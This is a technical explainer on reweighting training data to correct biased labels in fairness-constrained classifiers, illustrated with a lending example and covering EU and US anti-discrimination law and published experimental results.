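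These experiments constrained training instead of using weights, but Jiang and Nachum ran a reweighting loop with and without membership as an input. They measured the discrepancy between each group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate. On the Adult census data, the loop cut the discrepancy from 0.117 to 0.004 when the classifier used membership and from 0.111 to 0.033 when it didn't. Hiding membership left a larger discrepancy on four of their five datasets and didn't reduce the error rate on any of them. It raised the error rate from 35.4% to 42.6% on a dataset of criminal defendants.

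Requiring developers to hide group membership also gives them an incentive to add features that predict the group but not the outcome, since these can improve the fairness score. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that deploying such a model may amplify the injustice it was meant to address.

### European law on collecting the data

European data-protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so a developer who reweights by sex has to meet only the ordinary rules. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally made an exception for the special categories, but only for providers (the companies that develop a system) and only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Most credit scoring and recruitment systems are high-risk under the Act.

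The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) of the AI Act, according to the legislative tracker BILL, and inserted a new Article 4a. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. The new article lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*). The first condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists further conditions, including technical limits on re-use, strong security and deletion of the data once the provider has corrected the bias. The article also extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

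Reweighting probably meets the first condition fairly easily, since the weights depend on the group of each real applicant. The deletion rule is harder to reconcile with an iterative method. A lender that deletes its group membership data after the last round can't check next year's decisions or compute new weights without collecting the data again, even though the Act separately calls for developers to deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning.

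Article 4a of the EU AI Act permits lenders to process data on group membership, but it does not settle whether reweighting complies with anti-discrimination law. The Act's duties on high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment include checking training data for bias. These duties now start on 2 December 2027, more than a year later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

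### American law on using it

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, which is using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without good reason. Reweighting is meant to reduce disparate impact, but it may itself be disparate treatment because it gives B a lower cut-off than A on the recorded labels.

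The federal government now takes a broad view of disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is a Justice Department memo of 9 June to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute. It argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if the aim is to alter racial balance, and that the victims are "members of the racial group who are balanced down". Its main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better on it.

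The memo deals with exams, background checks and hiring goals, but its reasoning extends easily to reweighting. A developer who sets weights by race and retrains until approval rates match intends to change the racial balance, and hiding race from the final model doesn't change that intention. The memo also condemns guidelines that invite employers to "adjust workforce composition until a racial target is reached", which nearly describes a reweighting loop that aims at demographic parity.

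One reply is that New Haven threw out the results after people had taken the exam, whereas a developer adjusts the model before anyone applies. Lipton and colleagues note that training a model with group membership and then hiding it from the model resembles designing a fair test in advance, which fits the *Ricci* ruling. But they think a model that reconstructs membership from other features should be as legally suspect as one that uses it directly.

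A stronger reply is that the weights correct an error in the labels and give nobody a preference. In the biased-label scenario, the weighted classifier is slightly stricter with B than with A. The memo accepts race-based decisions only as a remedy for specific instances of past discrimination, and *Ricci* requires an employer to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A lender that had rechecked its officers' files and found the wrong labels would have a much better case than one that had assumed equal base rates. It might still lose, because the remedy applies to everyone in the group, not only to the people the officers misjudged.

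Jiang and Nachum consider reweighting legally safer than changing labels because a court might see changed labels as falsified data. This difference doesn't matter for disparate treatment, since their weights depend on each person's group just as the changed labels would. Both methods lead the lender to the same decisions, because changing the labels would also get the promising half of B approved.

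The memo also makes it harder to sue an employer that leaves a gap uncorrected. Title VII lets plaintiffs win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Under the memo's strict reading, the alternative must be neither less effective nor more costly, and a debatable case isn't enough. Suppose an employer had the lender's figures. The reweighted classifier is actually more accurate, but it looks slightly less accurate when judged against the records, so a plaintiff who proposed reweighting would probably lose. To win, the plaintiff would first have to show that the records were wrong.

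The memo changes neither the statute nor court precedent, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, according to the law firm AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*. An employer may therefore be sued either for leaving a gap or for closing it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She regards disparate-impact law as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring, because liability can depend on whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. The EEOC is moving away from that approach. It rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action in July 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has submitted for White House review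 a plan to withdraw its guidelines on hiring tests.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, although the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a guide for bank examiners, lists exceptions such as a lender's test of its own compliance. Many lenders would therefore have to infer group membership, which introduces errors.

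The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) provides that the statute does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau reasons that the statute's text prohibits discrimination without mentioning effects, and that regulators had found the effects test only in the legislative history. The rule also tightens the conditions for special purpose credit programmes, through which a lender could openly reserve loans for a disadvantaged group. It took effect on 21 July 2026, and a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington seeks to overturn it, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Massachusetts case against Earnest suggests that state authorities may still expect lenders to look for gaps between groups, which requires recorded or inferred group membership.

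## Weights derived from a model of the bias

Kamiran and Calders compute their weights only from the number of people with each combination of group and label, without modeling how the labels became wrong. Jiang and Nachum derive theirs from an assumption about the decision-makers, and the derivation shows which kinds of bias such weights can undo exactly.

### Officers who stay close to the truth

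For applicants with identical features x, let p be the true chance of a positive label and q the chance in the records. Jiang and Nachum assume that the true chances satisfy the chosen fairness measure and that the decision-makers tried to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their amount of bias allows.

Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one set of applicants it is

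q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. In the biased-label story, 90% of B's promising half is creditworthy but only 36% has a positive label, which gives a divergence of 0.86. In the unpromising half, 10% is creditworthy and 4% has a positive label, which gives a divergence of 0.03.

Jiang and Nachum calculate the amount of bias using a function c(x, y), which they choose to match the fairness measure. For demographic parity, c is 0 for a negative label. For a positive label, it is 1/Z − 1 for members of the protected group and −1 for everyone else, where Z is the group's share of the data. B makes up a fifth of the lender's data, so for positive labels c is 4 for B and −1 for A. Averaging q·c over all applicants gives B's rate of positive labels minus the overall rate. In the records, this is 20% − 44%, or −0.24.

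### What the assumption implies

Finding the closest labels with a given bias is a minimization under a constraint. The usual technique is to add the constraint to the quantity being minimized, multiplied by a number λ, and to look for the q that minimizes the KL divergence plus λ·c·q. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) − λc

Taking exponentials and rearranging,

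true odds = recorded odds × e^(λc)

Under this assumption, bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every member of a group, however well qualified they are. The lender's officers instead missed 60% of B's creditworthy applicants in each half. This cut the odds of a positive label to a sixteenth of their true value in the promising half (from 90:10 to 36:64), but only to three eighths in the unpromising half (from 10:90 to 4:96). If the officers had behaved as Jiang and Nachum assume and still given 20% of B positive labels, about 39 of those labels would be in the promising half and 1 in the unpromising half, instead of 36 and 4.

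Therefore, no single factor can correct the lender's records for both halves of the applicants. Multiplying the odds by 16 restores the promising half to 90%, but it raises the unpromising half to 40%, when only 10% of those applicants are creditworthy.

The assumption fits missing applicants better than wrong labels. If three quarters of B's creditworthy applicants never entered the data, the odds of being creditworthy fall to a quarter of their true value in every set of B applicants. Jiang and Nachum present their method as a correction for label bias, but its weights match Blum and Stangl's under-representation model more closely than their mislabelling model.

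The assumption also rules out some errors. If a set of applicants is certain to repay, its true odds are infinite and no finite factor can lower them, so the officers in this model can misjudge only people whose outcome was uncertain. Because c is −1 for A, the version for demographic parity also implies that officers who were too harsh on B were too lenient with A.

### Why weighting the records can replace the true labels

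Jiang and Nachum's main theorem is that training on the recorded labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels with a different mix of people. With W = e^(λc), positive labels get the weight W/(1 + W) and negative labels get 1/(1 + W), so the two possible weights for a person add up to 1.

The proof is short. Multiplying the recorded chance of each label by its weight gives something proportional to the true chance, because the ratio of the two weights is exactly the factor that turns recorded odds into true odds. So

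weight(x, y) × recorded chance(y | x) = φ(x) × true chance(y | x)

where φ(x) is the sum of the left-hand side over both labels and depends only on the features. The weighted loss on the recorded labels is therefore the ordinary loss on the true labels, in a population where people with features x count φ(x) times as much. This holds for any loss function.

The missing-applicants story shows how far reweighting can shift the population. The odds for B must be multiplied by 4, so B's positive labels get a weight of 0.8 and its negative labels 0.2, while everyone in A gets 0.5. In B's promising half, the positive labels then have a total weight of 36 × 0.8 = 28.8 and the negative ones 64 × 0.2 = 12.8. The positive share is 69%, matching the true share. But B's total weight is 64 against 400 for A, or 14% of the total, although B makes up 20% of the records and was 29% of the original applicants.

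Blum and Stangl's weight of 4 for B's positive labels, with every other label at 1, gives the same ratio without this side effect. B counts as 320 people, the number who originally applied. The difference doesn't affect a classifier flexible enough to fit each set of applicants separately. A simpler classifier, such as a single linear rule for both groups, has to compromise between them, and Jiang and Nachum's weights make that compromise favour A.

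Jiang and Nachum also prove that if the chances change smoothly with the features and λ is correct, a flexible classifier approaches the true chances as the training data grow. With n examples and D features, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4+2D)), so halving it with ten features takes about 17 million times as much data. If the data vary in only a few directions, the number of those directions replaces D.

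### The algorithm

The theorem needs the right λ, which the lender doesn't know. Jiang and Nachum look for it by training repeatedly:

1. Set λ to 0 for every protected group and every weight to 1, and train a classifier.
2. For each protected group, measure the gap Δ, which for demographic parity is the group's approval rate minus the overall rate.
3. Replace the group's λ by λ − ηΔ, where η is the step size. A group with too few approvals has a negative Δ, so its λ rises.
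4. For each person, add up the λs of all the protected groups they belong to, and let W be e raised to that sum.
5. Give each positive label the weight W/(1 + W) and each negative label the weight 1/(1 + W), and train again.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the last classifier.

Step 4 differs from the theorem, which has λ times c in the exponent, whereas the algorithm uses λ for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. For the lender this is an improvement, because it leaves A's labels, which are correct, alone. It also keeps a small group from getting an enormous weight after one round, since c would be 99 for a group that made up 1% of the data. The proof still works for these weights if the bias multiplied the odds of everyone in B by the same factor and left A's odds unchanged.

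### The lender's first rounds

Let B be the only protected group and let the step size be 1, as in Jiang and Nachum's experiments. The unweighted classifier approves 400 of the 1,000 applicants, none of them in B, so Δ is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. The table scales the weights so that a negative label has weight 1.

| | Gap Δ just measured | λ | Weight of a positive label in B | B's promising half, positive against negative | Decision on that half |
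|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | none | 0 | 1 | 36 against 64 | Refuse |
| After update 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 53.7 against 64 | Refuse |
| After update 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 80.1 against 64 | Approve |
| After update 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 80.1 against 64 | Approve |

The loop settles after two updates, with the promising half of each group approved. It also works in the variant where B's features are less informative, where Kamiran and Calders' weights narrowly failed. The weight there has to be between 3.17 and 5.25, and the third update brings it to 3.32.

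The loop stops adjusting as soon as the approval rates match, so the final λ is a poor measure of the size of the bias. In the biased-label story, the weighted classifier would give B's promising half a 56% chance of being creditworthy, when the true chance is 90%. This does no harm if the lender only approves or rejects applicants, but if it also sets interest rates from the scores, B's applicants will pay higher rates because of the officers' mistakes. If the lender measured the gap in average scores instead of approval rates, the loop would push λ towards 1.88, which gives estimates of 79% and 21% for the two halves. These are closer to the true 90% and 10% but still too near 50%, because the officers' errors don't have the form that the method assumes.

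In the accurate-label story, the loop goes through the same rounds and leads to the same 64 bad loans as Kamiran and Calders' weights. The theorem doesn't apply there because the method assumes that the true labels satisfy demographic parity, and with base rates of 50% and 20%, they don't.

For equal opportunity, the algorithm is the same except that Δ compares true positive rates. Jiang and Nachum have to measure these against the recorded labels because the true labels are unknown. B's recorded true positive rate is initially 0%, compared with 82% overall, so the first update raises λ to 0.82 and the lender then approves B's promising half.

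Equalized odds needs two multipliers for each group, one for true positives and one for false positives, and on the lender's records the two conflict. Approving B's promising half closes the gap in true positive rates but raises B's recorded false positive rate to 40%, so the loop then gives B's negative labels more weight. The classifier approves that half after the second update, refuses it after the third and approves it again after the fourth, so the decision depends on when the lender stops. Large steps can cause such swings in any version of the loop, but small steps would not prevent them here, because the best classifier fails equalized odds on these records.

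### Results on real datasets

Jiang and Nachum compared their loop with two alternatives. One trains a normal classifier and then sets a separate cut-off for each group. The other adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the gap. They tested all three on five datasets with four fairness measures, which were demographic parity, demographic parity with group membership hidden from the classifier, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The loop always ran for 100 rounds with a step size of 1.

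The loop had the smallest gap on test data in 15 of the 20 comparisons. The table below gives three demographic parity results and all five comparisons in which another method did better. Each cell lists the error rate, then the gap. COMPAS contains records on 7,918 criminal defendants and is used to predict reoffending. Communities covers 1,994 US communities and is used to predict which have high crime.

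| Dataset and measure | No correction | Separate cut-offs | Penalty in the loss | Reweighting loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 14.2%, 0.117 | 16.6%, 0.013 | 20.5%, 0.020 | 16.5%, 0.004 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 31.5%, 0.205 | 32.5%, 0.020 | 40.2%, 0.050 | 35.4%, 0.016 |
| Communities, demographic parity | 11.6%, 0.421 | 32.1%, 0.065 | 28.5%, 0.052 | 30.1%, 0.011 |
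| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 31.5%, 0.237 | 31.6%, 0.026 | 36.9%, 0.114 | 33.6%, 0.077 |
| Communities, equal opportunity | 11.6%, 0.551 | 17.6%, 0.058 | 28.5%, 0.090 | 26.9%, 0.083 |
| COMPAS, equalized odds | 31.5%, 0.237 | not applicable | 42.7%, 0.057 | 35.1%, 0.066 |
| Adult, equalized odds | 14.2%, 0.120 | not applicable | 19.0%, 0.016 | 14.6%, 0.022 |
| Adult, parity with membership hidden | 14.2%, 0.111 | not applicable | 20.5%, 0.020 | 17.4%, 0.033 |

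On Adult, the reweighting loop closed the parity gap but raised error by 2.4 points. On COMPAS, separate cut-offs for each group did almost as well as the loop on parity, with 2.9 points less error, and did clearly better on equal opportunity. A developer who is allowed to use group membership at decision time should try separate cut-offs before building a loop.

The demographic parity result on Communities is probably worse than it looks. High crime there means a crime rate above the 70th percentile, so a classifier that predicted low crime everywhere would be wrong about 30% of the time and have no demographic parity gap. The loop's classifier had an error rate of 30.1% and a gap of 0.011, so it may have learned to do little more than predict low crime everywhere.

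These error rates can't show whether the loop recovered the true labels. The test labels come from the same records as the training labels, so if the records are biased, a classifier that corrected for the bias would score worse on them, as the lender's weighted classifier does.

### A test where the truth is known

Jiang and Nachum ran one experiment with clean test labels. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, chose 20% of the training images at random and relabelled them all as 2. They then used the loop to make the classifier predict 2 for 10% of images, the rate in the true labels. Without any correction, the classifier got 88.18% of the test images right, compared with 97.85% for one trained on the true labels. Separate cut-offs reached 89.79% and the penalty in the loss reached 94.05%. The loop reached 96.16% in the 2019 preprint and 97.00% in the version published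 in 2020.

The loop recovered most of the lost accuracy even though this corruption breaks the method's assumption. A clear picture of a 7 has almost no chance of truly being a 2, so multiplying its odds by a moderate factor can't raise its chance of being labeled 2 to 20%. The weights still worked, as they do for the lender, because a classifier only has to get the most likely label right, and a rough correction is often enough for that.

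The experiment was easier than the lender's problem in other ways. The developers knew that 10% was the correct rate and gave it to the algorithm as the target. A lender that aims for equal approval rates is guessing that equal rates are correct. The corruption was also random, whereas an officer's prejudice may depend on an applicant's neighbourhood or job in ways that no group-wide weight can capture.

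### Weights for individual labels

Jiang and Nachum's loop gives every negative label in B the same weight, but the wrong labels are concentrated in B's promising half. In the biased-label story, 54 of that half's 64 negative labels are wrong, compared with 6 of 96 in the other half. A method that could estimate how likely each label is to be wrong could discount the first set heavily and leave the second nearly unchanged. If each of the 64 labels were weighted by its chance of being correct, they would weigh 10 in total against 36 for the positive labels, and the lender would approve that half without raising any weights.

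Krasanakis and colleagues proposed a similar method, adaptive sensitive reweighting, in 2018. It treats the fair labels as hidden and weights each example by how well its recorded label seems to agree with them. It repeats this over several rounds to balance accuracy against a fairness measure, either similar approval rates or similar error rates across groups. Krasanakis and colleagues report trade-offs on real and synthetic data that match or improve on those of earlier methods. Jiang and Nachum regard the strategy as similar to theirs but say that it has few theoretical guarantees.

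The extra flexibility also creates problems. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adaptive Sensitive Reweighting*, a summary of the technique, warns that the settings need careful tuning and may not carry over from one dataset to another, and that aggressive corrections can overfit to particular subgroups. A more basic difficulty is finding a source for the estimate of which labels are wrong. In the lender's data, a classifier trained on the records gives B's promising half a 36% chance of a positive label, so its predictions agree with the officers' decisions. Only the fairness target pushes against those decisions, and it is as much an assumption here as in Jiang and Nachum's loop.

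### Adding bias on purpose

Developers can test a correction more broadly by adding a known kind and amount of bias to the training part of a real dataset and leaving the test part unchanged. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* does this with Blum and Stangl's two models of bias. The researchers kept between 10% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive examples and, independently, between 10% and 100% of its negative ones, in 100 combinations. Separately, they flipped the group's positive labels at ten rates from 0% to 90%. This gave 110 versions of each dataset, and they trained every classifier five times on each version. They used Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset, a bank marketing dataset and one synthetic dataset.

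The error rates and gaps of many of the fairness methods varied widely from one version to the next, but those of three methods changed little. The three were Kamiran and Calders' fixed weights, Jiang and Nachum's loop, and exponentiated gradient, which also retrains on changing weights and returns a random mixture of classifiers. A variant of exponentiated gradient that returns a single classifier was very unstable.

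Stability alone has limited value, since a method can be stable and have no effect. Sharma's doctoral thesis, *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* (2026), gives averages over the 100 combinations with missing examples. The figures below are for logistic regression, and each gap is the difference between the two groups.

| Method | COMPAS: error | COMPAS: parity gap | COMPAS: equal opportunity gap | Adult: error | Adult: parity gap | Adult: equal opportunity gap |
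|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 32.4% | 0.206 | 0.126 | 15.6% | 0.171 | 0.134 |
| Fixed weights (Kamiran and Calders) | 32.7% | 0.198 | 0.123 | 16.0% | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Loop (Jiang and Nachum) | 39.0% | 0.066 | 0.018 | 15.6% | 0.125 | 0.019 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 33.3% | 0.070 | 0.029 | 16.6% | 0.107 | 0.016 |

On COMPAS, the fixed weights barely changed the gaps. Even the uncorrected classifier was stable on that dataset, with a parity gap that varied by only about 0.011 between combinations. On the German credit data, the fixed weights cut the average parity gap from 0.156 to 0.043 with no loss of accuracy.

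The loop closed most of the gap on COMPAS, but the error rate rose by 6.6 points even though the test labels had none of the added bias. If the loop had corrected only for the missing examples, the error rate should not have risen so much. The loop pushes towards equal rates whatever the cause of the gap, so it probably also removed differences between the groups that were already in the original COMPAS labels. That is a mistake if the original labels were fair, but this experiment can't test their fairness because it measures error against them.

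### An error bound that says nothing about the lender

*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* also gives a theoretical reason for the stability of the fixed weights. Suppose that only some of the disadvantaged group's positive examples remain in the data. Let α be the size of the smallest combination of group and label in the true population, divided by the size of the largest. Then, for any classifier, the weighted loss on the biased data is between α²/4 and 4/α times the true loss, regardless of what share of those examples remains.

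A second theorem turns this into a guarantee for the trained classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, after training on N examples,

true loss ≤ (16 / (α³β)) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N) + (16/α³) · (loss of the best classifier)

The lender's true population has 400 people in each of A's two combinations and 100 in each of B's, so α is 0.25 and 16/α³ is 1,024. The best classifier misclassifies about 10% of applicants. The theorem's upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 102 plus the first term, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

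A larger dataset would shrink only the first term. If a quarter of B's creditworthy applicants remained in the data, the lender would need about 31 million records to bring that term below 1 with 95% confidence. Balanced groups would help more, but even with α at its maximum of 1, the best classifier's error rate is multiplied by 16, so the bound is informative only if that rate is below 6.25%.

The theorem covers only missing examples. Its proof assumes that the people who remain in each combination of group and label are typical of everyone who belonged there, which is true when examples go missing at random. Mislabelling breaks this assumption, because 60 of the 160 people the lender recorded as negatives in group B are creditworthy and resemble the positives. The theorem also does not cover Jiang and Nachum's loop, whose stability in these experiments remains unexplained.

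## Weights that follow the gap between groups

Jiang and Nachum justify their weights with an assumption about how the decision-makers went wrong. Other researchers also reweight in rounds, but without this assumption. They choose a fairness measure, check the gap between groups in each round and give more weight to the group that is behind. Their methods work with many classifiers and several fairness measures, but they push any gap towards zero, including one that accurate labels would produce.

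### Fair training as a game

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, treat fair training as a game between two procedures. One, the learner, chooses a classifier. The other chooses a multiplier λ for each fairness constraint. Both act on the same total:

error rate + Σ λₖ · (violation of constraint k − tolerance)

The learner makes this total as small as it can, and the other procedure makes it as large as it can. For demographic parity, each group has two constraints, which stop its approval rate from going too far above or too far below the overall rate. Each round has three steps:

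1. Give every constraint a score θₖ, which starts at 0, and set λₖ = M·exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)). M is a ceiling on the sum of the multipliers.
2. Turn the multipliers into a cost for approving and a cost for refusing each person, and train the classifier that minimises the total cost.
3. Measure the classifier's violations, and add the step size times (violation − tolerance) to each score.

The method is called exponentiated gradient because of the exponential in its first step. It stops when neither procedure can change the total in its favor by more than a small amount ν.

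The second step is a form of reweighting. Without fairness constraints, a decision has a loss of 1 if it contradicts the recorded label and 0 if it agrees. When B is behind, the multipliers subtract d from the loss for approving a member of B. They also add d/4 to the loss for approving a member of A, because A has four times as many people. An example's weight is the difference between the losses for approving and rejecting, and its training label is the decision with the lower loss.

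| Example | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Weight | Label used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, recorded positive | 1 | −d | 1 + d | Positive |
| B, recorded negative | 0 | 1 − d | 1 − d, or d − 1 if d is above 1 | Negative, or positive if d is above 1 |
| A, recorded positive | 1 | d/4 | 1 − d/4 | Positive, while d is below 4 |
| A, recorded negative | 0 | 1 + d/4 | 1 + d/4 | Negative |

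The classifier then approves a set of B applicants if the share with a positive label is above (1 − d)/2. This share is 36% in the promising half, which is approved if the discount d is above 0.28, and 4% in the unpromising half, which is approved only if d is above 0.92. Any discount between these two values gives the lender the right classifier.

### Why some examples train against their label

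Once the discount exceeds 1, approving a member of B with a negative label carries a smaller penalty than refusing them, even though approval contradicts the record. Subtracting the discount from the example's weight would make it negative, which ordinary training software can't handle. A negative weight on a negative label has the same effect as a positive weight on a positive label, so the method switches the label and uses a positive weight. *Reductions*, a user guide to the open-source library Fairlearn, which implements the method, describes this as using signed weights to "relabel and reweight" the data.

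The lender never needs a discount above 1, but the updates may still produce one. Suppose the lender sets M to 100, the tolerance to 0 and the step size to 0.02. The first classifier refuses all of B, and the update raises d from 0 to 1.36. In the second round, all 160 negative labels in B become positive with weight 0.36, and the classifier approves everyone in B. B is now ahead by as much as it was behind, so the next update returns d to 0 and the cycle repeats. With a step size of 0.005, d rises only to 0.34. The second classifier then approves the promising half of each group, and d stays at 0.34.

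Discounts may need to be larger when the classifier can't easily tell the groups apart, because the discount for B and the surcharge for A partly cancel among people with similar features. The method also alters some labels during training, although it leaves the stored records unchanged. This matters to a lender that chose weights over massaging to avoid altering labels.

### Why the result is a lottery

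The method returns the classifiers from all its rounds, with a probability for each. To decide a case, the lender draws one at random according to those probabilities, and no single classifier has to meet the constraints. Agarwal and colleagues allow this because drawing at random makes both the error rate and the constraint violations weighted averages over the classifiers, which guarantees that the game has a solution.

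The cycle above shows how a mixture can satisfy one fairness measure and still classify poorly. If the lender mixed its first two classifiers equally, everyone in B would have a 50% chance of a loan, however well qualified. Half of A gets a loan too, so demographic parity would hold exactly. The mixture would make 180 errors on the records on average, against 148 for the classifier that approves both promising halves. The stopping test would reject the mixture because it also trains a classifier on the average multipliers, and the average discount of 0.68 produces the better classifier.

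In other cases, a lottery is the only useful way to meet the constraint. Only two deterministic rules for the lender's four sets of applicants satisfy equalized odds exactly on the records. One refuses everyone and makes 440 errors, and the other approves everyone and makes 560. The best lottery makes 268. It approves everyone in B's promising half, along with a random 96% of A's promising half and a random 34% of A's unpromising half. About 135 members of A's unpromising half get loans, and about 122 of them are not creditworthy.

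These loans are made only to match B's recorded false positive rate of 40%, which the officers' mistakes inflate. Measured against the true labels, the lottery is right for 78% of applicants, the uncorrected classifier for 82%, and the weighted classifier for 90%. In this example, choosing the most accurate classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the biased records does more harm than making no correction.

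Because Fairlearn draws a classifier at random for each applicant, two people with identical features may get different answers, and someone who applies twice may be refused and then approved. Fixing the random seed makes the results reproducible but doesn't give a refused applicant a better reason for the decision.

A developer can avoid this by trying a grid of multipliers and keeping a single classifier. With two groups and demographic parity, the grid has only one dimension, and for the lender any discount between 0.28 and 0.92 works. Agarwal and colleagues found that grid search sometimes missed the smallest gaps on the training data but performed very similarly on test data. With four groups, the grid needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they consider too much computation.

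### What the game guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture's error rate exceeds that of the best mixture satisfying the constraints by at most 2ν plus sampling error. Each violation exceeds its tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/M plus sampling error. Raising the ceiling M tightens the limit on violations but requires more rounds. With M at 100 and ν at 0.01, the worst-case limit for demographic parity with two groups is about 2.6 billion rounds. Fairlearn stops after 50 by default, so a developer should check the gap it reached. The library also limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be twice the limit.

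The sampling error in each constraint depends on the number of people used to estimate it. The lender would estimate B's recorded true positive rate from 40 people, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the rate is 90%. A more basic limit is that the guarantee applies to the population as the records represent it, including any bias they contain.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with Kamiran and Calders' fixed weights, relabelling and separate cut-offs for each group. They tested logistic regression and boosted decision trees on Adult, COMPAS, Dutch census data and records of law students. Their method generally matched or beat the others. The fixed weights gave good accuracy but often left a substantial gap between groups, while separate cut-offs removed the gap but sometimes made more errors. Almost all the methods lost little accuracy, except on the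 Dutch data.

*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) reports that exponentiated gradient reduced the equal opportunity gap to exactly zero on Adult and on the German credit data, with accuracies of 76.1% and 70.0%. Predicting the more common label for everyone would give almost the same accuracies, since *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) lists that label's share as 75.7% in its version of Adult and 70% in the German data. The method had probably settled on a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, which removes the gap but makes the classifier useless.

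Boubekraoui and colleagues extend the game to more than two classes and to several fairness measures at once, including a combination of demographic parity and equalized odds. Developers should be careful with that combination, because it can prevent a classifier from distinguishing creditworthy applicants from the rest. A group's approval rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remainder times its false positive rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same error rates and approval rate, their true and false positive rates must be equal. The lender's recorded base rates are 50% and 20%, so a classifier that met both measures exactly would approve people recorded as creditworthy no more often than the rest. Allowing some tolerance leaves room for a useful classifier, but the two constraints still tend to reduce its accuracy.

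### AdaFair

Boosting already reweights training examples in rounds. Its best-known form, AdaBoost, trains a series of simple classifiers called weak learners, often rules that use a single feature. After each round it raises the weights of the examples the latest learner misclassified. The final classifier, or ensemble, combines the learners' predictions by a vote in which a learner with error rate e has α = ½ log((1 − e)/e) votes.

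Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019), in *AdaFair*, add the fairness gap to this update. For an example that the latest learner misclassified, the new weight is

new weight = old weight × exp(α·c) × (1 + u) / Z

Here c is the learner's confidence in its wrong answer, Z rescales the weights to sum to 1, and u is the fairness gap. If the ensemble has a higher false negative rate for one group, misclassified positive examples from that group get a u equal to the difference in rates, and those from the other group get a u of 0. The same rule applies to misclassified negative examples, using false positive rates. Examples the learner classified correctly keep their old weight, apart from the rescaling.

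Suppose the lender's first weak learner is its unweighted classifier, which approves only the promising half of A. Its error rate on the records is 12%, so it has 1.0 votes. It misses all of B's positive examples and 10% of A's, so u is 0.9 for B. If the confidence is 1, the weight of each positive example in B is multiplied by 2.71 × 1.9 = 5.1. In the promising half of B, the positive examples then have a total weight of 185 and the negative examples 64, so the second learner approves that half. But the second learner has only about 0.58 votes, fewer than the first learner's 1.0, so the ensemble still refuses everyone in B.

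Iosifidis and Ntoutsi therefore measure the gap for the whole ensemble so far, not for the latest learner. The second learner has no gap in false negative rates, so measuring it alone would remove the extra weight while the ensemble was still turning down B's applicants. The ensemble's gap is still 0.9, so any positive example in B that the latest learner misses still gets the factor of 1.9.

The AdaFair experiments used Adult, COMPAS, a bank marketing dataset and a larger set of US census records, with up to 200 rounds. The measure of unfairness was the sum of the gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates, which runs from 0 to 2. When the weights were based on the latest learner's gap instead of the ensemble's, this sum rose by 0.52 on Adult, 0.45 on the larger census data and 0.15 on each of the others.

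The experiments also show that a method can narrow the gaps between groups while missing most of the positives in both. Only 6% of people in the larger census dataset have a positive label. On that dataset, AdaFair and the reweighting method of Krasanakis and colleagues both reduced the sum of the gaps to 0.02, compared with 0.28 for ordinary AdaBoost. But AdaFair found more than 80% of the positives in both groups, while the other method found fewer than 20%. On Adult, AdaFair's true positive rates were higher than the other method's by 29 points for women and 22 points for men.

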